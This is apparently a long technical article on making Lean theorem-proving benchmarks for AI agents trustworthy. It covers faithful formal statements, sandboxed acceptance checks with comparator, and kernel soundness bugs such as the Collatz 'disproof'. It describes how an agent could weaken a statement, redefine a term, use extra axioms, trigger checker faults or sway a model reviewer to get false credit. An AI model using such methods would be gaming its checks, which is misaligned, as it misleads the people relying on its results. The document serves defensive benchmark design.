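The automatic checkers from the audit take little compute and give the same result every time, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had language models sort 55 warnings, of which 42 were real faults and 13 false alarms. GPT-5.2 removed ten of the false alarms, but also seven of the real faults. The researchers still report that this filter kept every known fault when they applied it to all of ProverBench.

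They also asked models to compare Lean statements directly with the original problems. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labeled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person checking them would have to examine many good statements too. It was much better at noticing missing conditions or wrong definitions than at judging whether the logic of a translation was right. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may be more precise.

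In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original, and other models compare the two English versions. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Each Lean statement had to pass two juries. One compared the back-translation with the original, and the other checked the Lean code for contradictory hypotheses and trivial solutions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each cast three votes in each jury, and a statement needed at least two positive votes from each model to pass that jury.

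The second jury is needed because back-translation can hide an error. A model that translates `b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5` into English will probably write an ordinary formula, without mentioning that the subtraction is cut off at 0. The model that wrote a rejected statement could revise it for up to five rounds using the jurors' objections, so some statements may have passed because they became more convincing rather than more accurate.

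Of the 398 statements, 221 (56%) passed. Yang and colleagues call these provisional and say the percentage does not measure accuracy, since no experts checked the Lean statements. The agents they tested proved none of the 221, so there is no evidence of accuracy from proofs either.

Han and colleagues compared automatic methods with expert judgments. Their benchmark, ShadowBench, required agents to translate advanced theorems into Lean and prove them, and experts examined the results that compiled. The experts also examined translations of ProofNet problems by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each method agreed with the experts. The row for rejecting everything is calculated from the share of translations the experts accepted.

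| Method | ShadowBench | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything that compiles | 17.8% | 80.0% |
| Reject everything | 82.2% | 20.0% |
| Majority of nine votes from three language models | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Automatic proof of equivalence with a reference statement | 80.6% | 65.6% |
| Shadow tests | 98.8% | 100% |

On ShadowBench, the language models agreed with the experts less often than a rule that rejects everything would have, and on ProofNet they did no better than a rule that accepts everything. Their votes were still somewhat informative, since 86.5% of the ProofNet statements they accepted were faithful, compared with 80% of all those that compiled. Yang and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure, so these results don't apply directly to their work, but they are a reason not to treat a jury's approval as proof of accuracy.

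The best method in the table breaks the intended theorem into simpler consequences, which Han and colleagues call shadows. For "if A, then B and C", the shadows are "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". A new translation passes if Lean can derive each shadow from the translation, and the translation from all the shadows together. On ShadowBench, this method never accepted an unfaithful statement but rejected about 7% of the faithful ones, mostly because of mismatched names.

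In strict logic, any two proved theorems imply each other, so such tests show little when the translation and the shadows all have proofs. The method works because it uses fixed, short derivations. In 77% of cases a single step is enough, and a single step would normally fail if the two statements were about different things. The main limitation is that someone must first write a correct formal version of the theorem. The method can therefore grade an agent's translations, but it can't confirm that the benchmark's own statements are correct. Han and colleagues had to withdraw one of their problems after finding an error in its reference statement.

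Human review helps but isn't enough by itself. MechGeo's three experts overlooked 22 false statements, and the CLEVER audit found errors in half of that benchmark's handwritten specifications. A version of miniF2F corrected through a detailed human audit still had eight certified faults. Reviewers may find more if they write a complete proof, because Lean makes them spell out every assumption. When Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalized a branch of statistics this way in *AI4SLT*, they found assumptions that standard textbooks had left implicit. The work took about 500 hours, even with help from Claude.

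For advanced mathematics, reading the statement can be a large task. Buzzard gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math's system has proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof rules out a definition that omits one of these groups, because the theorem would then be false. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and only someone who read the definitions could notice.

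## Checking that a submitted proof is genuine

Even when a formal statement is correct, a benchmark can credit an agent that hasn't proved it. The agent writes the code, and Lean code can redefine words, add assumptions and run other programs while it compiles. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated code as malicious. An agent can produce a misleading proof without intending to deceive, because if it tries enough variations, it may hit on one that passes for the wrong reason.

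A careful acceptance check has six steps:

1. Keep the statement and its definitions in a file that the agent cannot edit.
2. Compile the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the computer.
3. Compare the theorem in the submission with the original statement.
4. Reject `sorry` and every axiom except the three standard ones.
5. Export the finished proof and check it again in a separate process.
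6. Record the version of every tool.

Comparator, the program that judges submissions to Lean Eval, carries out steps 2 to 5. Lean's developers built it for AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems.

### A fixed statement and a sandbox

An agent that can edit the statement may weaken it, perhaps only to remove an error message. For each Lean Eval problem, Lean therefore prohibits changes to the statement, the settings, and a short file that passes the agent's theorem to comparator.

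The trusted statement contains `sorry` in place of a proof, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that Lean lets other code cite such a statement as if someone had proved it. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without letting other code use it. The axiom check in step 4 also catches proofs that cite a `sorry` statement, because they depend on `sorryAx`.

The sandbox is necessary because compiling a Lean file can run any program the file contains. A hostile submission could delete files or rewrite the challenge to make it easier. According to *Comparator*, the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the sandbox lets a submission read any file but write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder.

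This protection fails if someone has compiled the submission outside the sandbox on the same machine, because that earlier build could have changed the challenge. Agents compile their own work constantly, so the final check needs a clean copy of the trusted files. A submission can also read other files, so the designer should keep reference proofs off that machine.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a harness that also restricts the agent while it works. On PutnamBench, the agent got the compiled library but not the folder with the reference solutions. Agents that could run shell commands could connect only to the model's provider, so they couldn't download a solution.

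### Comparing meanings instead of text

The simplest way to compare statements is to look for the original text in the submission. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Pythagoras-Prover* for a family of small open provers. They count an attempt as a success if it compiles without errors, has no gaps and contains the target statement word for word. The text match catches an agent that replaces the theorem with an easier one, but not an agent that keeps the text and redefines a term in it.

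Lwin gives the example of `IsGreatest`, which in Mathlib means that m belongs to a set and no element of the set exceeds it. If a submission redefines `IsGreatest` so that m only has to belong to the set, "1 is the greatest element of {1, 2, 3}" becomes provable. The theorem still looks the same, and it compiles.

Comparator compares the two statements after Lean has elaborated them, when every name points to a particular definition. The statements must match, and so must every definition they depend on, directly or indirectly. For `FermatPositive`, this includes the definitions of the natural numbers, addition, powers and "less than". A redefined word or a changed notation therefore shows up as a difference.

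FORALL-LEAN-AGENT uses a lighter method during its own checks. It compares the text, ignoring spaces and comments, and a separate guard rejects new definitions that would change what a name in the statement refers to. For Lean Eval, it also runs comparator.

### Axioms and native_decide

For an ordinary proof of the Fermat task, the command `#print axioms challenge` might print:

```
'challenge' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
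```

If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap. Any other additional name means the proof depends on an extra assumption, which could be the theorem itself.

Extra axioms can also come from `native_decide`, a faster version of the tactic `decide`. With `decide`, Lean settles a statement by a computation that the kernel checks, which can be very slow if, for instance, the statement covers every number up to a million. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the computation to machine code, runs it and accepts the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and any fast replacement code in the libraries, which together are much larger than the kernel.

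In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a built-in text function in Lean whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. Combining the two results produced a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor marked the theorem as proved. The kernel had worked correctly from the axiom it was given. `#print axioms` listed that axiom, so a benchmark with the usual axiom rule would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days.

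Banning `native_decide` also excludes some proofs that are probably correct. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 197 miniF2F proofs by the prover Kimina-Prover-72B and found that 186 used only the standard axioms, while the other 11 used `native_decide`. A designer should therefore announce the ban in advance, so that agents can look for another proof.

Allowing the tactic safely is difficult. Since version 4.29, Lean has created a separate axiom for each computation, with a name derived from the theorem's. A checker can allow all names that fit the pattern, but Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the guide to a proof-checking tool, warns against this for untrusted code. An agent could declare a false axiom with a matching name.

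The axiom rule is harder to apply to unfinished software projects, where existing lemmas may already depend on `sorry` or `native_decide`. In Lwin's tests on 100 VeriSoftBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them under the benchmark's own rule, which allows inherited axioms, but only 88 of the proofs used just the standard axioms. Claude Opus 5 also solved every task, both with and without the harness, and 96 of its proofs with the harness used only the standard axioms, compared with 89 without it. So for at least some tasks, the agent could avoid the doubtful lemmas.

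Axiom Math's tool lets the designer name the lemmas that may have gaps. It still checks those lemmas' statements but ignores errors in their proofs. Adding `sorryAx` to the permitted axioms wouldn't work, because the agent could then use `sorry` too.

### Rechecking the exported proof

So far, the check has relied on reports from the Lean process that ran the agent's code. That code could interfere with the process, for example by recording a theorem without sending it to the kernel. Comparator therefore exports the finished proof as text and has the kernel check it in a separate process that never runs the agent's code.

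A bug that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 shows why this separation helps. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), hostile code could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was not affected.

The text format also matters because Lean loads compiled files straight into memory, so a deliberately corrupted file could be used to attack the program that opens it. An older tool, lean4checker, also sends stored proofs through the kernel again, but it relies on these files being intact. SafeVerify, the validator that h1 uses, also works with compiled files. Its Reservoir page suggests searching the source code for certain constructs and banning them, because they are hard to detect after compilation.

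### Success with no theorem behind it

In the spring of 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and reported a record score on PutnamBench. Jiang (2025) started a discussion of the results, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on Lean's chat forum. A day later, Wang Jingting pointed out that two proofs in DeepSeek's paper seemed to prove nothing of substance. Both relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma to finish the current goal. Another user, Jason Rute, noticed that one proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

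If `apply?` finds no suitable lemma, it can list partial matches and fill the gap with a hidden `sorry` so that a person can keep working on the rest of the file. Lean normally warns that the proof uses `sorry`. In these proofs, a second error made Lean stop before it recorded the theorem or issued the warning, and Lean did not report that error either. Because Lean reported no error or warning, DeepSeek's harness counted a success, although the kernel had never received a proof.

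The defect affected at least three proofs, one from miniF2F and two by the smaller version of the model for PutnamBench. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, expected the miniF2F score to change by less than a percentage point. The developers fixed the defect in Lean 4.20.0. The kernel had not accepted anything false, so the defect was not a soundness bug.

Rute also worked out which checks would have caught the affected proofs. An ordinary build would have missed them. lean4checker on its own would also have missed them, because there was no theorem for it to recheck. `#print axioms` would have caught them by failing with an error because the theorem did not exist, rather than by listing `sorryAx` as intended. An acceptance check must therefore confirm that the required theorem is present, since a file with no theorems can build without errors.

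Comparator's documentation suggests that the tool does address this defect, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not. Comparator looks for the named theorem in the exported submission, and a theorem that Lean never recorded would not be there.

The ProofGate audit later found that all 438 of DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs used only standard axioms. DeepSeek may have replaced the faulty proof by then, or the audit may have missed it.

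The defect matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many proofs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a faulty checker determines the reward, training can also make the model more likely to write whatever triggers the fault. According to Rute, DeepSeek had described the combination that triggers the defect as common in the smaller model's proofs. Another participant in the discussion recommended using the safest available check during training, even though it is slower, because retraining a model would cost more than running the slower check. This participant also warned that an axiom check might not catch the next fault.

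Pythagoras-Prover shows that this advice has not become standard. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward if its proof compiled and matched the statement. Leang and colleagues describe no axiom check, and they evaluated the model in 2026 with a version of Lean that predates the fix. The rules as described would not exclude proofs like DeepSeek's, though this does not show that any of the model's proofs are faulty.

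### Versions and stored proofs

The result of a check can depend on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a test of 26 Lean files that an AI-written website cites as evidence. Two of the files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0. For a separate, unchanged one-line example about even numbers, Lean 4.35.0 listed two axioms and 4.36.0 listed three. The example relies on a basic fact about equality, and the newer version uses a different proof of that fact. All three axioms are standard, so most benchmarks would accept both results, but a benchmark that banned `Classical.choice` would not.

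Lean Eval fixes the versions of the sandbox, the exporter and comparator, according to its page on Reservoir. This makes results repeatable, but an old version keeps its faults, as with Pythagoras-Prover. A designer can use a fixed version for the main test, then recheck successful proofs with a current one and repair any that no longer compile.

The designer should also store the exact file that passed. FORALL-LEAN-AGENT calculates a digest of each submitted file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It accepts a proof only if the file that compiled, the file the reviewer approved and the file on disk all have the same digest. Publishing the proofs lets outsiders check them too. The ProofGate audit could not check Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F results, because the released "proofs" were only the problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

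### What simpler checks miss

The table compares four checks, each used on its own.

| Failure | Successful build | Text match | Axiom list | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the statement | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| The agent redefines a word in the statement | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The proof uses an extra axiom | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
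| The proof uses `native_decide` | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Lean reports success but has recorded no theorem | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The code records a theorem without a kernel check | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The original statement is wrong | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Designers can combine the simpler checks. In a February 2026 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, the developer of one benchmark described a harness that treated warnings as errors, banned 19 words, including `sorry` and `native_decide`, and inspected the axioms. These checks catch most accidents, but the list of banned words covers only the tricks its author thought of. Johan Commelin, who maintains parts of Mathlib, replied that comparator was the recommended way to check AI-generated proofs.

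A language model can also review submissions. In FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, a fresh model recompiles each proof without seeing how the first model arrived at it, then checks for weakened statements, redefined names, changed answers and circular arguments. On PutnamBench, the reviewer approved 662 of the 672 accepted proofs in the first round and the other ten in the second. The review accounted for $1.20 of the average $4.72 cost per problem. Lwin doesn't report how many bad proofs the reviewer would catch. Measuring that would require a test with planted faults.

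When a model reviews a proof, its verdict can change from one run to the next, and a persuasive comment in the code might influence it. Model review is therefore a poor substitute for comparator, but it can reject an answer that merely repeats the question, which comparator can't do. Comparator's documentation requires a separate check for such answers in every task with an answer slot.

Comparator also assumes that the trusted files are correct, the sandbox is secure, and comparator itself works properly. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* announces a wager that these assumptions will fail in public within a year. Its authors win if an AI-generated proof passes comparator and attracts at least two experienced Lean users, who then take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. A subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count.

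### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any Lean code that supposedly proves a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote it. He was responding to OpenAI's release of mathematics papers the month before. In slightly different words, the questions on Xena are:

1. Does the Lean statement match the ordinary mathematical statement?
2. Does the code compile?
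3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A computer can check that a proof compiles if it has enough memory. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. A computer can also compare the proved statement with the intended one and list the axioms used. Finally, it can check the proof with other kernels, but they might share a bug, so their agreement is strong evidence rather than certainty.

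Answering the first question requires someone to understand the mathematics. A benchmark designer can answer it once, before any agent starts, but a reader of OpenAI's papers has to answer it for each paper.

*The Footprint Moved* applied all four questions to the website's 26 files. Six kernels accepted every file, and the machine checks found only the two broken files and some out-of-date lists of axioms. AI agents found the more serious problems under the first question, when they compared the files with the website's text and identified 13 places where the text claimed more than Lean had proved.

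### Disproofs and paired tasks

If a task accepts disproofs, the judge should also derive the negation from the trusted statement instead of relying on the agent's version, because an agent might negate only the conclusion, as in `not_five`. With comparator, the designer can generate a second challenge file with the negation. The agent chooses which challenge to answer, and comparator checks its submission as usual.

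These two challenges can also serve as an alarm. If the check ever accepts both a statement and its negation, something is broken, even if the two proofs come from different agents. To find the cause, the designer can try to combine the proofs:

```lean
theorem alarm (P : Prop) (proof : P) (disproof : ¬ P) : False :=
  disproof proof
```

This theorem is harmless, because it only says that a proof and a disproof of the same statement together prove `False`. The useful test is to apply it to the two submissions:

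| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Lean cannot find one of the theorems | The check accepted a success message with no theorem behind it |
| The two statements do not fit together | The judge formed the negation wrongly, or a submission changed a definition |
| They fit, but the proof of `False` uses an extra axiom | The axiom check failed |
| They fit and use only standard axioms | The kernel or Lean's logic has an error, or the code bypassed the kernel |

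When the designer already knows whether a statement is true, a single submission can reveal a faulty check. For example, `FermatClaim` is false, so a check that accepts a proof of it must be faulty. Any benchmark can include a few false statements for this purpose, even if it otherwise asks only for proofs. The designer should leave them out of the score, since an honest agent can't prove them.

The alarm does not go off if an agent uses a fault only to "prove" true statements. To make detection more likely, the designer can give agents a statement and its negation as separate prove-only tasks. An agent that can exploit a fault to prove anything may then solve both. This is especially useful for open problems, because nobody knows in advance which of the two proofs should be impossible.

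## Errors in the proof checker itself

A soundness bug is an error in a proof checker that lets it accept a proof of something false. One such bug is usually enough to prove everything, because an agent can combine the false proof with a disproof to get `False`, and every statement follows from `False`:

```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (bug : False) : P :=
  bug.elim
```

Here P can be any statement, including the negation of another one. An agent with a proof of `False` could therefore prove or disprove the statement in every benchmark task. It could prove `FermatClaim`, which is false, or settle the continuum hypothesis, which Lean's axioms leave open. The axiom check would not help, because a proof that exploits a kernel bug doesn't need an extra axiom. By contrast, the contradiction that Trail of Bits derived with `native_decide` left one in the list.

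### Faulty logic or faulty software

Mathematicians have good reason to trust Lean's logic, although in principle the fault could lie there. Lean is based on type theory, whereas most mathematicians are used to the set theory ZFC. In a 1997 paper, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ZFC into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into ZFC with added axioms for some extremely large infinite sets (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

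In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that a statement about natural numbers, or about sets of them, has a proof in Lean's logic exactly when it has one in ZFC with such axioms. So if Lean's rules allowed a disproof of a true conjecture about natural numbers, this set theory would allow one too. But the kernel, the program that applies Lean's rules, can apply them wrongly.

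### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is nearly a century old, and nobody has found a counterexample.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof in Lean, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains why the disproof was invalid in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

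The kernel mishandled data types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle the list inside the tree, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. Some types also carry a label that none of their stored data mentions, such as a unit of meters or feet attached to a number. These labels disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could use a meaningless expression as a label and derive `False` from it. Ordinary Lean code can't do this, because the elaborator checks the labels. An attacker has to write a program that builds the definition and sends it directly to the kernel.

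nanoda did check the labels, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked one field out of a structured value, nanoda did not check that the expression named the right kind of structure. The disproof exploited both bugs at once. In the place where Lean's kernel never looked, it put an expression that the faulty nanoda would accept.

About a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean, nanoda was fixed in response to a report from Jeremy Chen, so only out-of-date copies of nanoda accepted the disproof. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. In Lean's release notes (2026), they warn that the bug worked even against comparator and urge users to update nanoda as well.

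Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. An agent with web access could likewise read about a bug before a benchmark's designer has installed the fix.

### Which bugs survive rechecking

A kernel bug is most dangerous to a benchmark if the kernel still accepts the false proof when comparator rechecks it after export. Other bugs, such as the one Lean's developers fixed in version 4.32.1, can be exploited only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference, Patrick Hulin found that bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was fixed six days before the Collatz bug.

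Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, list kernel fixes for six definite or possible soundness bugs, including the two from July. The notes classify only two of the six as surviving export: the Collatz bug and an error in recognizing which universe levels can turn out to be `Prop`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found four of the six with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all four.

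Selsam continued the search with OpenAI's internal models, which found three more ways to prove `False`. De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, and Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 describe the faults:

| Fault | What went wrong | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier comparisons | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on what the kernel had compared before | Rejected both exploits |
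| Test for whether a type is a statement | The kernel answered "no" when it should have rejected the input | Accepted the false proof |
| Counter in Lean's runtime | The counter overflowed, so Lean could reuse memory that was still in use | Unaffected |

The second fault is dangerous because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. Lean must therefore prevent anyone from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, if one proof contained 0 and another proof of the same statement contained 1, the extracted numbers would have to be equal, giving 0 = 1. The faulty test let an attacker get around this protection.

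nanoda accepted the same false proof, and the notes mention no unrelated bug in nanoda, so it probably contained the same mistake. Lean's developers believe that another checker, lean4lean, did not. Carneiro (2024) presented it in *Lean4Lean* as the first complete alternative to the official kernel for Lean 4. It is written in Lean, and its page on Reservoir, *Lean-for-Lean*, warns that it is not really independent because it derives from the official kernel. It did share the Collatz bug. So the less independent checker apparently avoided a mistake that the more independent one made.

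The overflow attack needs a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026) also report a problem with GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large whole numbers. Older versions of GMP could give wrong results in rare cases, so Lean now requires a newer version.

Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Earlier in 2026, people working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* describes another, which became public in August. Rocq lets users switch off its universe checks inside one part of a file. At the end of that part, Rocq reported that the checks were on again, but the kernel still accepted terms that violated them. Users could therefore prove `False` without any axioms. The project's public list of critical bugs, which still uses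 the old name Coq, goes back to version 8.0.

Nearly all the Lean findings came from people looking for bugs. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. That is reassuring about past scores, though he would not have seen an exploit that nobody noticed.

### The dispute over second checkers

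The Collatz case revived an old argument about whether proof assistants should store proofs. Lean keeps each finished proof as an object that other programs can check. Isabelle follows Robin Milner's design from the 1970s, in which "theorem" is a protected data type and a program can create a theorem only by applying the kernel's rules of inference. The programming language enforces this restriction, so the system can discard each step after carrying it out instead of storing the proof.

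Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026), the original developer of Isabelle, criticized Lean's approach in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He called stored proofs "dead weight" because they take up memory without making the system safer. He also questioned the value of independent checkers, since he knew of none that had caught a soundness error missed by a kernel, and nanoda had just missed this one.

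Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory or the simpler type theory behind the HOL family of proof assistants, developers construct recursive data types and functions from a few basic principles. This is laborious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. Lean builds recursive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to people who care most about soundness. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

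De Moura's postmortem appeared two days later. He doesn't mention Paulson in it, but he draws the opposite conclusion about second checkers. Fooling both checkers took a different bug in each, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. De Moura also defends stored proofs because they let the kernel run in its own process. He rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict which programs can send definitions to the kernel. An attacker could still write corrupted compiled files or alter memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input itself.

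The August findings weaken both arguments. nanoda rejected several false proofs that Lean's kernel had accepted, so a second checker can catch such errors, although the researchers already knew about these. But nanoda also accepted one false proof, apparently because it shared a mistake with Lean's kernel, so an attacker doesn't always need two distinct bugs to fool both checkers.

Paulson's criticism of large kernels is better supported, since several of the bugs involved recursive types. Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels. However, a simpler logic would not have prevented the overflowing counter or the wrong arithmetic in GMP. Stored proofs are also more useful to a benchmark than to a mathematician working alone, because the judge can check an agent's proof without running the agent's code alongside the kernel.

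### Verified kernels

On October 15, de Moura (2026) announced a broader response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean 4.35.0 has a command, `lake check`, that runs in a sandbox, where it exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. A further copy of the official kernel runs with extra protection against memory corruption, so that it stops instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

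con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, such a model assigns a set to every type and an element of that set to every value of the type. `False` has no values, so its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would need an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

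The con-leche kernel rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm that would let it accept a proof of `False`. It is also fast. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. According to Breitner, Lean users used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

However, the consistency proof is about con-leche's Lean code, while the computer runs a compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler, its runtime or its arithmetic with large numbers could still produce a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A false proof that depends on a fault in Lean's compiler would probably fail in con-ron, because Rust has a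 different compiler and runtime.

The consistency proof still has to assume that the set theory behind the model is consistent, because by Gödel's theorem Lean can't prove its own consistency outright. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in theory have hidden a gap, though other kernels can recheck it. One also has to trust that the hardware works correctly and that the exporter writes out the theorem the task asks for.

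lean4lean is not yet fully verified. In August its consistency proof did not cover recursive data types, the area of the Collatz bug. De Moura says that completing this part would have exposed the bug, and in October he expected the verification to take a few more months. He also warns that external kernels don't yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Most benchmark submissions are far smaller.

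### Consequences for a benchmark

On Xena, Buzzard calls it too simple to say that Lean verification means little because Lean has had a soundness bug. For a benchmark, the bugs are a reason to make results easy to recheck. When designers record versions, they should include the version of every external kernel. "Checked with nanoda" is not enough, because a copy that accepted the Collatz disproof and one that would have rejected it were only a week apart.

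Designers also need to know which versions a bug affects. The security advisory on the Collatz bug, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, covers every version before 4.32.2 and the test version 4.33.0-rc1. It says that Lean's own kernel also failed to check structure names properly, the kind of mistake that de Moura describes in nanoda. Lean tightened that check in 4.33.0, but the notes for that version describe the change as a precaution rather than a soundness fix.

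Rechecking old solutions matters most after a soundness fix. Lean's leaderboard, Lean Eval, opened in June, before the fixes. Nothing suggests that any of its early solutions are false, but rechecking them would take little effort. Rechecking is easiest if the designer has stored the exported proofs, because newer kernels can then check them without recompiling the agents' code, as long as the export format hasn't changed.

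An old proof may still be correct even if a newer kernel rejects it. Since August, for example, Lean's kernel has refused by default to handle whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes. A correct proof that uses such a number would now fail unless the limit were raised. The benchmark's designer should find the cause of a rejection before removing the solution from the score, then publish the old and new scores with the kernel version used for each.

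A person should also review surprising solutions, such as short proofs of famous conjectures and proofs that one kernel accepts and another rejects, before they are announced. The reviewer should check any code that sends definitions straight to the kernel, even if the result is unremarkable, because an agent could use a proof of `False` to "solve" an ordinary exercise without raising suspicion.

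A reviewer of the Collatz disproof could have started with the mathematics. If some starting number never leads to 1, its sequence must either enter a different loop or grow without bound. A real disproof would normally show which of these happens and why, but a proof that first derives `False` doesn't need to. The reviewer could then try to prove `False` by the same method, as Gopinathan did. If that works, the solution has exposed a bug and is not evidence about the conjecture.

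## What a success rate shows about reasoning

The disproof of `odd_of_prime` applies the claim to 2 and cites the library fact `Nat.prime_two`. To write it, an agent must judge that the claim is false, think of 2, recall the name of the fact, and write code that Lean accepts. The agent can replace some of these steps with search, by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on until the claim fails. A score records only the result, so agents with the same success rate can be good at different things.

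Suppose every task needs four such steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It solves 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the tasks. A second agent that always gets three of the steps right, but gets the fourth right only 66% of the time, has the same score. If the fourth step is recalling library names, a perfect search tool would raise the second agent's score to 100% but the first agent's only to 73%.

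A designer can separate these abilities by comparing two versions of a task that differ in one respect, though other factors can blur each comparison:

| Ability | Comparison | What can blur the result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the property holds | True-or-false answers without proofs, corrected for guessing | Surface clues in the statements |
| Finding the idea | With and without a proof in English | The model may know the proof already |
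| Recalling library names | With and without library search, or with all names changed | Searching uses up turns |
| Writing valid code | With and without error messages, when the agent already has an English proof | An error message can also expose a gap in the agent's argument |
| Searching at scale | One attempt against many | Extra attempts also give the agent more chances to recall a name |

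### Credit for guessing

On a true-or-false test, an agent earns points for lucky guesses. Suppose half the statements are true, and the agent knows the answer to a share k of them and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets half its guesses right, so its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2,

which gives k = 2a − 1. An accuracy of 79% therefore means that the agent knew 58% of the answers. In Stage 1 of the magma challenge, the best cheat sheet that Cázares tested raised accuracy on one set from 59.75% to 79.25%. The corrected figures are 19.5% and 58.5%, so the improvement is twice as large as it first appears.

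The formula fails if the test has unequal numbers of true and false statements. In the challenge's set of 69 hard problems, 45 implications are false, so an agent that always answers "false" scores 65%. By the formula, it would know 30% of the answers. A better estimate adds the share of true statements the agent gets right to the share of false ones it gets right, then subtracts 1. For the agent that always answers "false", this gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The estimate also works when an agent favors one answer, as long as it knows true and false statements equally well. Cázares found such a preference in one model, which answered "true" almost every time and scored about 53% when a provider's settings suppressed its reasoning.

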